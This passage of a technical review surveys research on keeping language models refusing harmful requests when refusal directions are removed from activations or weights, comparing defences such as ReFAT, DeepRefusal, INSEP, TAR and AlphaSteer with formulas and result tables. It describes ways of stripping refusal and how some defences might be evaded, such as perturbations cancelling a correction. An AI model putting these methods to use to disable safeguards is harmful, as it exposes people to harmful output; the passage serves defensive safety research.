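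A perturbation recomputed for the defended CaffeNet had a fooling rate of 42 percent, much lower than the rectifier's 87 percent. The difference is partly due to training, because Borkar and colleagues had trained this version further on perturbations computed against the correctors, much as in adversarial training. On ResNet-152, a similar version kept 73.1 percent accuracy under recomputed perturbations, close to the 72.7 percent that Mummadi and colleagues published for shared adversarial training. Much of the robustness of correctors inside the network may therefore come from training against an adaptive attacker.

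### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that survives an adaptive attack has been shown to resist only that attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of damage, so it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

A simple way to obtain such a proof is to track ranges instead of single values. Suppose a class score is 2a − b, where a and b are pixel values of 3 and 1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.5. The score must then lie between 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and 2 × 3.5 − 0.5 = 6.5. If the scores of all other classes stay below 3.5, no permitted perturbation changes the label. In a deep network, the computer calculates these ranges layer by layer, and they tend to become wider than necessary, so the proof can fail even when the network is safe.

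A certificate against universal perturbations can be less strict than one against perturbations chosen separately for each image. Suppose the network misclassifies one image only if a certain pixel gets brighter, and another only if that pixel gets darker. No single perturbation can cause both errors, so a verifier that checks the images together can certify 50 percent accuracy, while one that checks them separately can certify only 0 percent.

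Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, applied such a verifier to groups of five images. For each group, it proves a minimum accuracy when the same perturbation, within the pixel limit, is added to all five. The average of these minimums over a test set is a guaranteed minimum accuracy when one perturbation is added to every image in the set. Actual accuracy under such an attack may be higher, because the worst perturbation can differ from group to group, while a universal attacker must use the same one for all of them. The guarantee covers only the exact network and images tested, and only perturbations within the pixel limit. For new images, it is a statistical estimate.

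Xu and Singh also trained networks to be easier to certify. For each image in a batch, they found a damaging perturbation and trained the network to resist it, and small variations of it, on the other images. They left out the original image because a network doesn't need to resist a perturbation that harms only the image it was made for, which isn't universal. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255.

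| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Certified, against tailored perturbations | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| Certified, Xu and Singh | 63.1% | 39.9% |

When the researchers also trained each image against its own perturbation, ordinary accuracy fell to 50.2 percent and certified accuracy barely changed. Dropping this stricter requirement therefore improved ordinary accuracy, but the network still misclassified more than a third of ordinary images. Their method did much better when the perturbation limit was only 2 out of 255, with 83.5 percent ordinary and 67.0 percent certified accuracy.

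The verifier guaranteed only 0.9 percent accuracy for universal adversarial training, while Shafahi and colleagues had measured 91.6 percent under attack for a network with the same ordinary accuracy. The true worst case lies between these figures, because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation and the verifier's figure is only a lower bound. Verifiers often greatly underestimate worst-case accuracy for networks that weren't trained for certification, so the low figure isn't evidence that a perturbation could severely reduce accuracy.

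### Conditions for carrying over to refusal

To protect refusal, a defence has to act on what the attacker changes. In vision, the attacker changes the image, and every defence above acts on the perturbation at the input or later. An activation perturbation enters partway through the model, so a filter on prompts can't remove it and a certificate for input changes doesn't cover it. The defender would have to start the training, the sensitivity penalty or the proof at the layer where the perturbation enters. Developers can do this during training because they have full access to the activations.

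The defence also depends on a limit on the size of the perturbation. Borkar and colleagues tested several defences on perturbations larger than the pixel limit of 10 used in training, again with half the images perturbed. When the limit rose to 15, CaffeNet with the rectifier fell from 94 to 60 percent of its normal accuracy, barely above the 54 percent it reached with no defence. The team's own correctors weakened more slowly, to 85 percent at a limit of 25. In vision, a defender can argue that people would see perturbations much larger than this. Perturbations to activations have no such natural limit, and the random vectors that weakened refusal were 75 percent as long as a typical activation.

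Detectors and correctors also require the defender to control the running system. In the vision experiments, even an adaptive attacker who knew every detail of a defence could change only the image. The attacker couldn't switch off the corrector or add the perturbation after the corrector had run. An operator who hosts a language model can enforce the same restriction, but once someone has downloaded the weights, only defences trained into them can still work.

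## Can a model be trained to keep refusing when its activations are shifted?

A developer can adapt adversarial training to refusal by perturbing a model's activations during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation. Some remove the refusal direction, some search for the most damaging vector, and some add random noise. Image classifiers retrained on a fixed set of perturbations stayed vulnerable to new ones. So the most informative test is to compute a new refusal direction on the retrained model and remove it.

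### Do prompt attacks exploit the same weakness?

Users of hosted models can't edit activations, but they can write prompts. If prompts that get past refusal work by shrinking the refusal component, the weakness matters for hosted models too, and one kind of training might protect against both these prompts and direct edits to activations.

Researchers looked for a geometric explanation of text attacks before anyone had described a refusal direction. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues extended universal perturbations to text by finding triggers, short strings of mostly meaningless tokens that made the early language model GPT-2 produce offensive text. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) suggested that a trigger acts like a single vector that approximates the meaning of the text it was optimised to produce. They averaged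 GPT-2's final-layer activations over each sentence and reduced the results to fewer dimensions. The trigger was close to its target texts and far from sentences on other subjects.

The evidence was thin. Two more triggers, optimised for anti-vaccination and flat-Earth claims, also landed near sentences arguing the opposite, and sometimes produced such sentences. The compression method can distort distances, and the GPT-2 model had only 117 million parameters. The hypothesis resembles the dominant-feature account of image perturbations, but it can't explain how a prompt overcomes refusal, because GPT-2 had no refusal training.

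Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested the link to refusal directly. They collected prompts from four attack methods that had succeeded against a Llama 3, a Mistral or a Gemma model, and measured how each method shifted the activations on average. The shifts pointed partly against the refusal direction, far more than chance would predict. The researchers then ran the successful prompts again while resetting the refusal component to m, its average for the same requests without the attack:

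h′ = h − (r · h) r + m r

With the component restored, the attacks almost stopped working.

Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so a high refusal component might block almost any prompt. The experiment shows that the attacks fail unless this component is low, but they may also do more than lower it.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested a prompt attack on one retrained Gemma 2 model. The attack reduced the activation along the refusal direction by 96 percent, and the model complied with 82 percent of harmful requests. Restoring the lost component cut compliance to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length, as a control, left compliance at 80 percent, so the direction of the correction mattered, not just its size. Across six attack methods, prompts reduced the activations'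 cosine similarity with the refusal direction by up to 83 percent.

Ordinary users can't apply a fixed vector, but they can lower the refusal component with a prompt. The prompt might suppress refusal itself, or it might make the request look harmless, which also lowers the component. Training a model to refuse without the component should help in the first case, but in the second the model may no longer recognise anything to refuse. Yu and colleagues report failures consistent with this limit. After their training, some prompts still succeeded by moving the conversation into another language or an unusual style of English.

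### Removing the refusal component during training

Yu and colleagues call their method refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. It fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removes the refusal component from the activations with probability p. The loss for one harmful request x is

−p log P(refusal | x, component removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | x)

A second term, computed without removing the refusal direction, trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Training changes the activations, so the method recomputes the direction every four steps from small samples of harmful and harmless requests. This takes about 1.5 times the forward computation of normal fine-tuning, whereas methods that search for a perturbation took about ten times as much computation.

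The saving depends on the claim that removing the refusal component is close to the worst possible perturbation. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing the refusal direction with 99 random directions of equal length, and refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. (Their formulas, as printed, measure how strongly adding a direction promotes refusal, but near a flat boundary this mirrors the effect of subtracting it.) This test is too weak to establish the claim, because in 4,096 dimensions the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the worst direction. A vector with a similarity of 0.1 would outrank nearly all of them and still be far from the worst direction.

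The researchers' own results were good. The table shows compliance rates before and after training, averaged over three automated judges. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. The last column shows the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model | Refusal component removed | Most successful of four prompt attacks | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
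| Llama 3 8B | 53% → 10% | 30% → 13% | 65.9 → 65.2 | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% → 21% | 77% → 29% | 58.9 → 58.2 | 92% → 88% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% → 19% | 61% → 12% | 52.0 → 52.4 | 89% → 89% |

The protection against activation edits also worked against prompts, as the shared-mechanism account predicts. However, it is unclear from the main description of the test whether the researchers recomputed the direction on the finished model.

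Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, recomputed the direction after training. They retrained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ReFAT and five other published defences. When they removed the new direction from a Qwen 2.5 model, its harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it. They also gave each model a combined score for safety, answer quality and knowledge, and on five of the eight models ReFAT scored worse than no defence. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results.

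Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran ReFAT at its default settings, so their results may understate how well it can work. Still, until another team reproduces the original figures, they are weak evidence that ReFAT protects against a recomputed direction.

### A fixed direction at random places

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removes the refusal direction only at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It computes the direction once before training and keeps it fixed. Each layer is selected with probability p, and each token within a selected layer is also selected with probability p, so on average the removal affects a share p² of layer-token pairs. The method also trains the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful answer.

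Xie and colleagues separately tested removing the original direction and removing one recomputed after training. In Llama 3 8B, removing the original direction produced 92.5 percent compliance before training and 0.4 percent after, and removing the recomputed direction produced 0.2 percent. Gemma 7B did almost as well. In Llama 2 7B, however, removing the original direction after training produced no compliance, while removing the recomputed one produced 37 percent, a weakness that testing only the original direction would have missed.

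The amount of removal during training also mattered. These are results for Llama 3 at different values of p.

| p | Share of pairs affected | Compliance, recomputed direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

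Light removal gave almost no protection, probably because the model could restore the refusal component from the untouched layers and tokens instead of learning another way to refuse. Heavy removal made the model refuse half of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke wrongful refusals. Xie and colleagues chose a setting of 0.5, at which Llama 3's MMLU score barely changed and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75 to 72 percent. Conversation quality scores fell in all four models, by 0.4 to 1 point out of 10.

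Recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, worked much worse in this setting. Llama 3 trained this way complied with 76 percent of harmful requests when the researchers removed a direction computed after training. Training against fresh perturbations worked better for images, but Xie and colleagues found that the recomputed directions here were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Removing a direction that no longer controls refusal does little to train the model to resist, so fresh perturbations help only if they are also strong.

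### Searching for the worst perturbation

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed and Sheshadri and colleagues adapted to harmful requests, doesn't assume that any particular direction is important. It searches for a damaging perturbation to each request's activations and trains the model to withstand it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

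minimise over weights: max over δ of [ loss(safe reply) − loss(harmful reply) ], with ‖δ‖ < ε

The method computes both losses with δ added to the activations. The search for δ makes the safe reply less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training then does the opposite. Since the attacker may choose a different δ for every request, the method is like ordinary adversarial training on images, which is stricter than universal adversarial training.

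In theory, it should therefore cover every universal vector within the limit ε. But removing the refusal direction can move an activation farther than ε. Suppose ε is 6 and training pushes a flat refusal boundary to just over 6 units from each harmful request's activation. No perturbation within the limit can then cross the boundary. But if an activation's refusal component is 10 units long, removing it moves the activation 10 units, which can still carry it across the boundary.

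Three teams tested latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B by removing the refusal direction. None found strong protection, but their results differed widely. Compliance fell from 53 to 45 percent in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, from 92.5 to 91 percent with a recomputed direction in the one by Xie and colleagues, and from 92 to 51.5 percent in the one by Coalson and Hong. The teams used different judges and requests, and Yu and colleagues set the component along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests instead of zero.

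In tests by Coalson and Hong, training reduced Llama 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 66.5 to 7 percent, but the model also began refusing most harmless requests that sounded harmful. It answered only 10 percent of them, compared with 72 percent before training. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75 to 60 percent after training.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cuts the compute needed for the search by running it on a reduced version of the model. The study covers language models used as classifiers, so it doesn't yet show whether the method preserves refusal in open-ended conversation.

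### Random noise at fragile layers

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where a random perturbation weakens refusal most. They perturbed one layer at a time in 12 open models while each model replied to 100 harmful requests. When perturbed at its most fragile layer, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 41 percent of the requests, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B with 45 percent. These figures rose to 96 and 89 percent when a request was counted as successful if a perturbation at any layer worked. Counting this way exaggerates the effect, because it allows about 30 attempts per request. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one of 28 attempts would succeed about 95 percent of the time.

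Gu and colleagues scale the added vector to have the same mean and spread of entries as the activation, which makes the two equal in length, although they describe the perturbations as small. Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors only three quarters as long. Gu and colleagues also perturbed the activations before every generated token, so the effects accumulated over the reply.

As a defence, they fine-tune the model to give its original safe reply while noise perturbs a layer that had proved fragile for that request. They then average the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's abilities, choosing the mixture so that accuracy on common-sense questions falls by at most five percentage points. The table shows the results for three chat models on held-out attack cases.

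| Model | Compliance at the most fragile layer | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% |

In all three models, a different layer was the most fragile after training, so testing only the layer that was most fragile before training would have made the defence look better than it was. Gu and colleagues avoided this by testing every layer.

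The experiment is less informative about directed perturbations. Before the defence, gradient-guided perturbations made Llama 3.1 comply 82 percent of the time at its most fragile layer, twice the rate for random ones. A random vector has almost no component along the refusal direction, so training against such noise gives the model little practice at refusing without that component. The main comparison tested the defence only against further random noise and didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

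### Teaching longer refusals

Another approach changes what the model says when it refuses, rather than intervening on its activations. Labunets found that varying the openings of refusals made a single direction less effective in a small model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had already tried a related idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary requests with answers and 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They hoped that a richer refusal would depend on more dimensions of the activations.

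The researchers then computed candidate directions on each fine-tuned model and removed the one that weakened refusal most without making the output too incoherent. These are the refusal rates after removal.

| Model | Ordinary refusals | Longer refusals | Coherent replies after removal, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
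| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Removing the direction afterwards lowered them by about five more points in Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen model, whereas removing it from the original models had little effect on their scores. Refusal seems to have become more entangled with other abilities, as intended. In the fine-tuned version of the smaller Qwen model, removal reduced the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by 13 percent, compared with 38 percent in the original.

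The "refusal rate" in this comparison is the share of replies that a judge considered safe, so incoherent replies may have raised it slightly. The study also didn't measure wrongful refusals, according to Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations. The result is still striking, because the method never perturbs an activation and the direction was recomputed after training.

### Removing every direction found so far

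Coalson and Hong designed their training around the possibility that a defence fitted to one direction leaves others. They start by finding a direction that controls refusal, remove it and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find another direction, remove both and train again, for up to ten rounds. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the removal step is

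h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions together after training raised compliance from 0 to only 1 percent. In a comparison version, training removed only the newest direction in each round. Removing all ten of that version's directions raised compliance to 97 percent, because its training had not prevented it from relying on earlier directions again.

They also tested directions outside the training set. The first figure in each cell is the compliance rate after removing a difference-of-means direction, and the second is the rate for a direction optimised to control refusal. They appear to have recomputed both directions for each defended model.

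| Model | No defence | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

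On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3, DeepRefusal is weak mainly against optimised directions, which it didn't train against. Removing several optimised directions gave better protection, though a new one still worked on 17 percent of requests in Llama 3. Random placement makes a single direction harder to exploit but doesn't add directions to the training.

DeepRefusal's results also vary between laboratories. Xie and colleagues reported a weakness in Llama 2 and almost none in Llama 3, while Coalson and Hong found the reverse. With differences this large, a result from one trained copy of one model is weak evidence about the method in general.

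Wrongful refusals further complicate the comparison. Coalson and Hong fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmful openings followed by refusals, without editing its activations. When they then removed an optimised direction, this model complied with 16 percent of harmful requests, about the same as the 17 percent for the model trained with their own method. But this model answered only 26 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 92 percent for the other. A model can resist almost any perturbation by refusing nearly everything, so robustness figures are comparable only at similar rates of wrongful refusal. Coalson and Hong's method lowered the share of these harmless requests answered from 72 to 46 percent in Llama 2 and from 100 to 76 percent in Gemma 2 9B. General ability fell by less than one percentage point in every model.

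The method reduced average compliance to 1.6 percent across five models and six prompt attacks. Before training, the individual models had complied 11 to 48 percent of the time. No attack suppressed all the active refusal directions at once. But even after training, Llama 3 complied more than 80 percent of the time when the attacker wrote the start of its reply.

### Making the refusal direction uninformative

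INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, makes the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. During training, it reduces

separability = (distance between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

where both the distance and the variances are measured along the difference of means. If the means are 6 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 18. If they are 1 apart, it is 0.5. The method recomputes the direction at every step and concentrates on the requests that are easiest to separate. Other terms in the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it has to base refusal on something else.

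Brugere and colleagues also tested two other recent defences. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), described by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trains a model to refuse even after its refusal direction is removed. The method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts the parts of the model that read it. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with all directions computed on the defended model. Harm scores run from 0 to 1.

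| Training | Harm, difference of means removed | Harm, most damaging of four removal methods | Coherent replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 5% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 4% |
| Latent adversarial | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% | 8% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 6% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.06 | 54% | 33% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 6% |

ART looks strong in the second column but much weaker in the third, where the attacker can choose among several ways of removing directions. Refusal aliases has the lowest harm scores, but nearly half of its replies are incoherent. INSEP avoids both problems, and its MMLU score matches the original model's.

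A direct search might still find another direction, because reducing separability along the difference of means doesn't guarantee overlap along every direction. Suppose the two means differ by 1 along a first axis, where each group has a standard deviation of 5, and by 0.2 along a second axis, where each has a standard deviation of 0.02. The groups overlap almost completely along the difference of means, which lies close to the first axis, but they are ten standard deviations apart along the second. A model could base refusal on the second axis, and an attacker who optimised a direction for its effect might find it. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such an attacker. Optimised directions also worked best against Coalson and Hong's defence in Llama 3.

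### Retraining by someone who holds the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can ignore the refusal direction and retrain the model to comply. Brugere and colleagues tried this on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. After brief harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.73, and the seven defended versions scored between 0.71 and 0.79. None of the defences made a meaningful difference, including INSEP, which had a harm score of 0.15 under the most damaging removal method.

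Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusal survive such retraining. Kuo and colleagues examined two versions. The first, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning inside the training loop. If A(θ) stands for the weights after an attack on the weights θ, the objective is roughly

minimise over θ: average over simulated attacks A of [ refusal loss at A(θ) ] + loss on ordinary tasks at θ

This is adversarial training that perturbs weights instead of images or activations. Its protection depends on how well the simulated attacks represent real ones.

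The second version, SEAM, makes harmful retraining destroy the model's general ability. It trains the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks to point in opposite directions. Let g_harm and g_ordinary be these gradients. A small fine-tuning step of size η that reduces the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

−η (g_harm · g_ordinary)

which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. The attacker's model therefore gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to give harmful answers.

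Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead removed refusal directions from the weights. This edit uses no gradients, so it never triggers SEAM's mechanism. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. On one set of harmful requests, compliance in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13 to 85 percent without either defence, from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM, and from 5 to 26 percent with TAR. A single variant, chosen in advance using other requests, produced 58 percent compliance with SEAM and 6 percent with TAR.

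TAR gives some protection against an attack it wasn't designed for, although how much is uncertain. On another set of requests, Kuo and colleagues report 33 percent compliance for TAR in one table and 77 percent in another, apparently for the same test. Adding ART to either defence reduced the success of these attacks by 10 to 20 percent, according to their summary. Both defences also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

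Resistance to fine-tuning is also limited. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to the fine-tuning procedure defeated the safeguards. They attribute the remaining vulnerability to knowledge the model acquired before its safety training. As long as that knowledge is still in the weights, an attacker only has to weaken refusal, not teach the model anything new.

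## Can activation shifts be detected or corrected while the model runs?

A defender can also check or correct a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, much as detectors and correctors did for image classifiers. Most published tests of these defences use prompts written to get past refusal, so they give little information about how well the defences would resist a vector added directly to the activations.

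### Keeping activations in their usual range

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, first mapped the activations of Vicuna 7B, a chat model without dedicated safety training, for 32,507 prompts. Plain harmful requests formed a cluster, and most prompts that got past refusal were outside it. The researchers concluded that a closed "safety boundary" surrounds the harmful requests that the model refuses.

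One experiment tested whether the refusal boundary curves around harmful requests on all sides by shifting their activations in random directions. Longer shifts ended more refusals, as expected if it does. However, the scoring counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even nonsense. For one request, the model complied after a moderate shift and refused again after a longer one, which isn't expected if the boundary encloses a simple region.

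Their defence, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), replaces an entry x of the activation with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average entry at that layer, computed from harmful requests. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so x′ always stays within α of μ. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, an entry of 0.2 hardly changes, 1 becomes 0.92, 5 becomes 1.97 and 10 becomes 2.00. Small deviations from the mean survive only if α times β is close to 1, as it is here. An automated search chose the settings and limited the defence to two or three layers per model.

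Gao and colleagues report an average defence success rate above 98 percent. That figure fits Llama 2, which has had extensive safety training, but not Vicuna. The table shows how often each model refused 50 harmful requests with and without ABD.

| Form of the request | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| With an optimised string of tokens | 50% → 100% | 4% → 100% |
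| Fluent prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 98% → 100% | 6% → 44% |
| Prompt refined by another language model | 72% → 92% | 30% → 76% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 74% → 100% | 10% → 58% |

With ABD, the averages are 98.4 percent for Llama 2 and 75.6 percent for Vicuna. In a larger test on Vicuna with six attack methods, the average was 86.5 percent, but the figure for the evolved prompts was only 21 percent. Gao and colleagues suggest that ABD depends on the safety training a model already has. This is plausible because ABD returns activations to a region where the model normally refuses, and a model that has barely learned to refuse may have no such region.

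ABD had little effect on answer quality or running time. On 1,000 varied instructions, Vicuna's answers scored 3.33 out of 5 with ABD and 3.28 without it, and the running time rose by less than 1 percent.

Gao and colleagues tested ABD only against prompts, and its formula gives reason to doubt that it would stop direct perturbations. ABD mainly changes unusually large entries, but a vector can shift an activation substantially without creating many of them. Suppose an activation's 4,096 entries follow a bell curve around zero, and ABD changes only those more than three standard deviations out. It would change about 11 entries. A random push with 75 percent of the activation's length, the size Korznikov and colleagues used, would widen the curve by a factor of 1.25 and raise that number to about 67. ABD would leave the push to the other 4,029 entries intact. Removing a refusal component with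 a tenth of the activation's length would typically change an entry by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Gao and colleagues searched for ABD's settings using one kind of optimised string, and they don't report recomputing the other attacks against the defended model. They acknowledge that ABD could lead to new attacks. In vision, a corrector in front of the classifier lost nearly all its benefit once the attacker could take it into account, so ABD might also do worse in an adaptive test.

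### A correction that vanishes on harmless requests

Adding the refusal direction to every activation blocks harmful requests, but also many harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the addition depend on the activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh

The number λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix that should turn harmless activations into zero and harmful ones into the refusal direction r. To build Δ, the researchers first find the null space of the harmless activations, which contains the directions along which those activations have no component. A matrix P keeps the part of an activation inside the null space and deletes the rest. They then fit a second matrix M so that MPh is as close as possible to r when h is the activation from a harmful request. Δ is the product MP.

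Suppose activations have three entries, and the third is zero for every harmless request in the sample. The null space is then the third axis, and P turns (2, 1, 2) into (0, 0, 2). If harmful requests have a third entry of 2 and r is (−1, 0, 1), the fitted matrix adds (−0.5, 0, 0.5) times the activation's third entry. With λ = 1, this gives the following corrections.

| Activation | Example | Correction | Result |
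|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | Harmless request from the sample | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| (2, 3, 0.2) | New harmless request | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | (1.9, 3, 0.3) |
| (2, 1, 2) | Harmful request | (−1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (2, 1, 0) | Harmful request, third entry removed | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (2, 1, −2) | Harmful request, third entry reversed | (1, 0, −1) | (3, 1, −3) |

Real harmless activations extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so an exact null space would be nearly empty. Sheng and colleagues instead use the directions in which harmless activations extend least, which makes the correction for harmless requests close to zero but not exactly zero.

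AlphaSteer was tested on 100 harmful questions, each rewritten by seven existing prompt attacks. On average, it raised the share of attacks that failed from 48 to 92 percent in a Llama 3.1 model, from 21 to 97 percent in a Qwen 2.5 model and from 25 to 98 percent in a Gemma 2 model. An older method, which adds the refusal direction only if an activation resembles known harmful examples, averaged 67 to 81 percent. AlphaSteer's lowest result was 63 percent, against requests written in cipher to the Llama model.

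Adding the refusal direction to every request did even better against attacks, at 99 to 100 percent. A defense's success against attacks is therefore informative only alongside its results on harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer largely preserved the models' ability to follow instructions, solve math problems and answer harmless requests that sound harmful.

The last two rows of the table show what a direct perturbation could do. The correction is linear, so adding a vector v to the activation changes the correction by λΔv. A perturbation that cancels the harmful request's component in the null space also removes the correction, and one that reverses the component makes the correction push away from refusal. A vector added at a later layer would bypass the correction. The seven attacks all work through prompts, and none was designed to evade AlphaSteer, so AlphaSteer's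 high success rates against them don't show how well it would resist either kind of perturbation.

### Repairing a steering vector

A service that lets customers steer a model has an easier task, because it can inspect the vector before adding it. Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction is the obvious repair, but the audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that this left at least three quarters of the average shift in harmful compliance. In August 2026, Li and Kasneci, in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), proposed learning which direction to remove. If b is the learned direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

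v* = v − (b · v) b

They choose b to restore as much refusal as possible under two constraints. The repaired vector must change the model's behaviour in nearly the same way as the original, and it mustn't make the model refuse more harmless requests than it would without steering.

To measure refusal, they use the probabilities of a small set of words that often appear in refusals, such as "cannot". Let p(s) be the probability of word s without steering and q(s) its probability with the repaired vector. The quantity to minimise is

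sum over refusal words s of p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

averaged over the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, that word contributes 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the contribution is −0.09, so the method can make refusal stronger than it was originally. During the search, the weight on each constraint grows while the vector violates it and shrinks once the vector satisfies it.

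Li and Kasneci tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The compliance rates below are averages over plain harmful requests and six prompt attacks. The last column shows how much of the intended change in behaviour remained after the repair.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Effect kept |
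|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction undid 13 to 45 percent of the damage. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The flat model predicts this if the learned direction lies closer to the boundary's normal.

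With a repaired vector, the rate of false refusals on harmless requests that sound harmful was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering. This result depended on the constraints. Dropping both for one Llama vector lowered harmful compliance slightly further, but it raised false refusals by 50 points and eliminated the intended effect. Removing two learned directions instead of one brought no clear improvement. In one test on the smaller Qwen model, it lowered harmful compliance by another two points but more than halved the intended effect.

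The drop below the unsteered compliance rate in the Qwen models calls for some caution. It often occurred whether the researchers added or subtracted the repaired vector, although with a flat boundary, adding and subtracting would have opposite effects. Some attack prompts may be tuned so closely to the unsteered model that almost any change to the activations could make them fail. Li and Kasneci call three of their attacks adaptive, but in their main account they don't say whether they recomputed the prompts against the repaired vectors.

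All the original vectors were also ordinary ones that weakened refusal by accident. A supplier who knew how the repair works could try to build a vector whose advertised effect depends on the same component that weakens refusal. The method then couldn't remove the damage without violating its first constraint. The service could reject the vector when the repair fails, but nobody seems to have tested the method this way.

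### Screening vectors and limiting their strength

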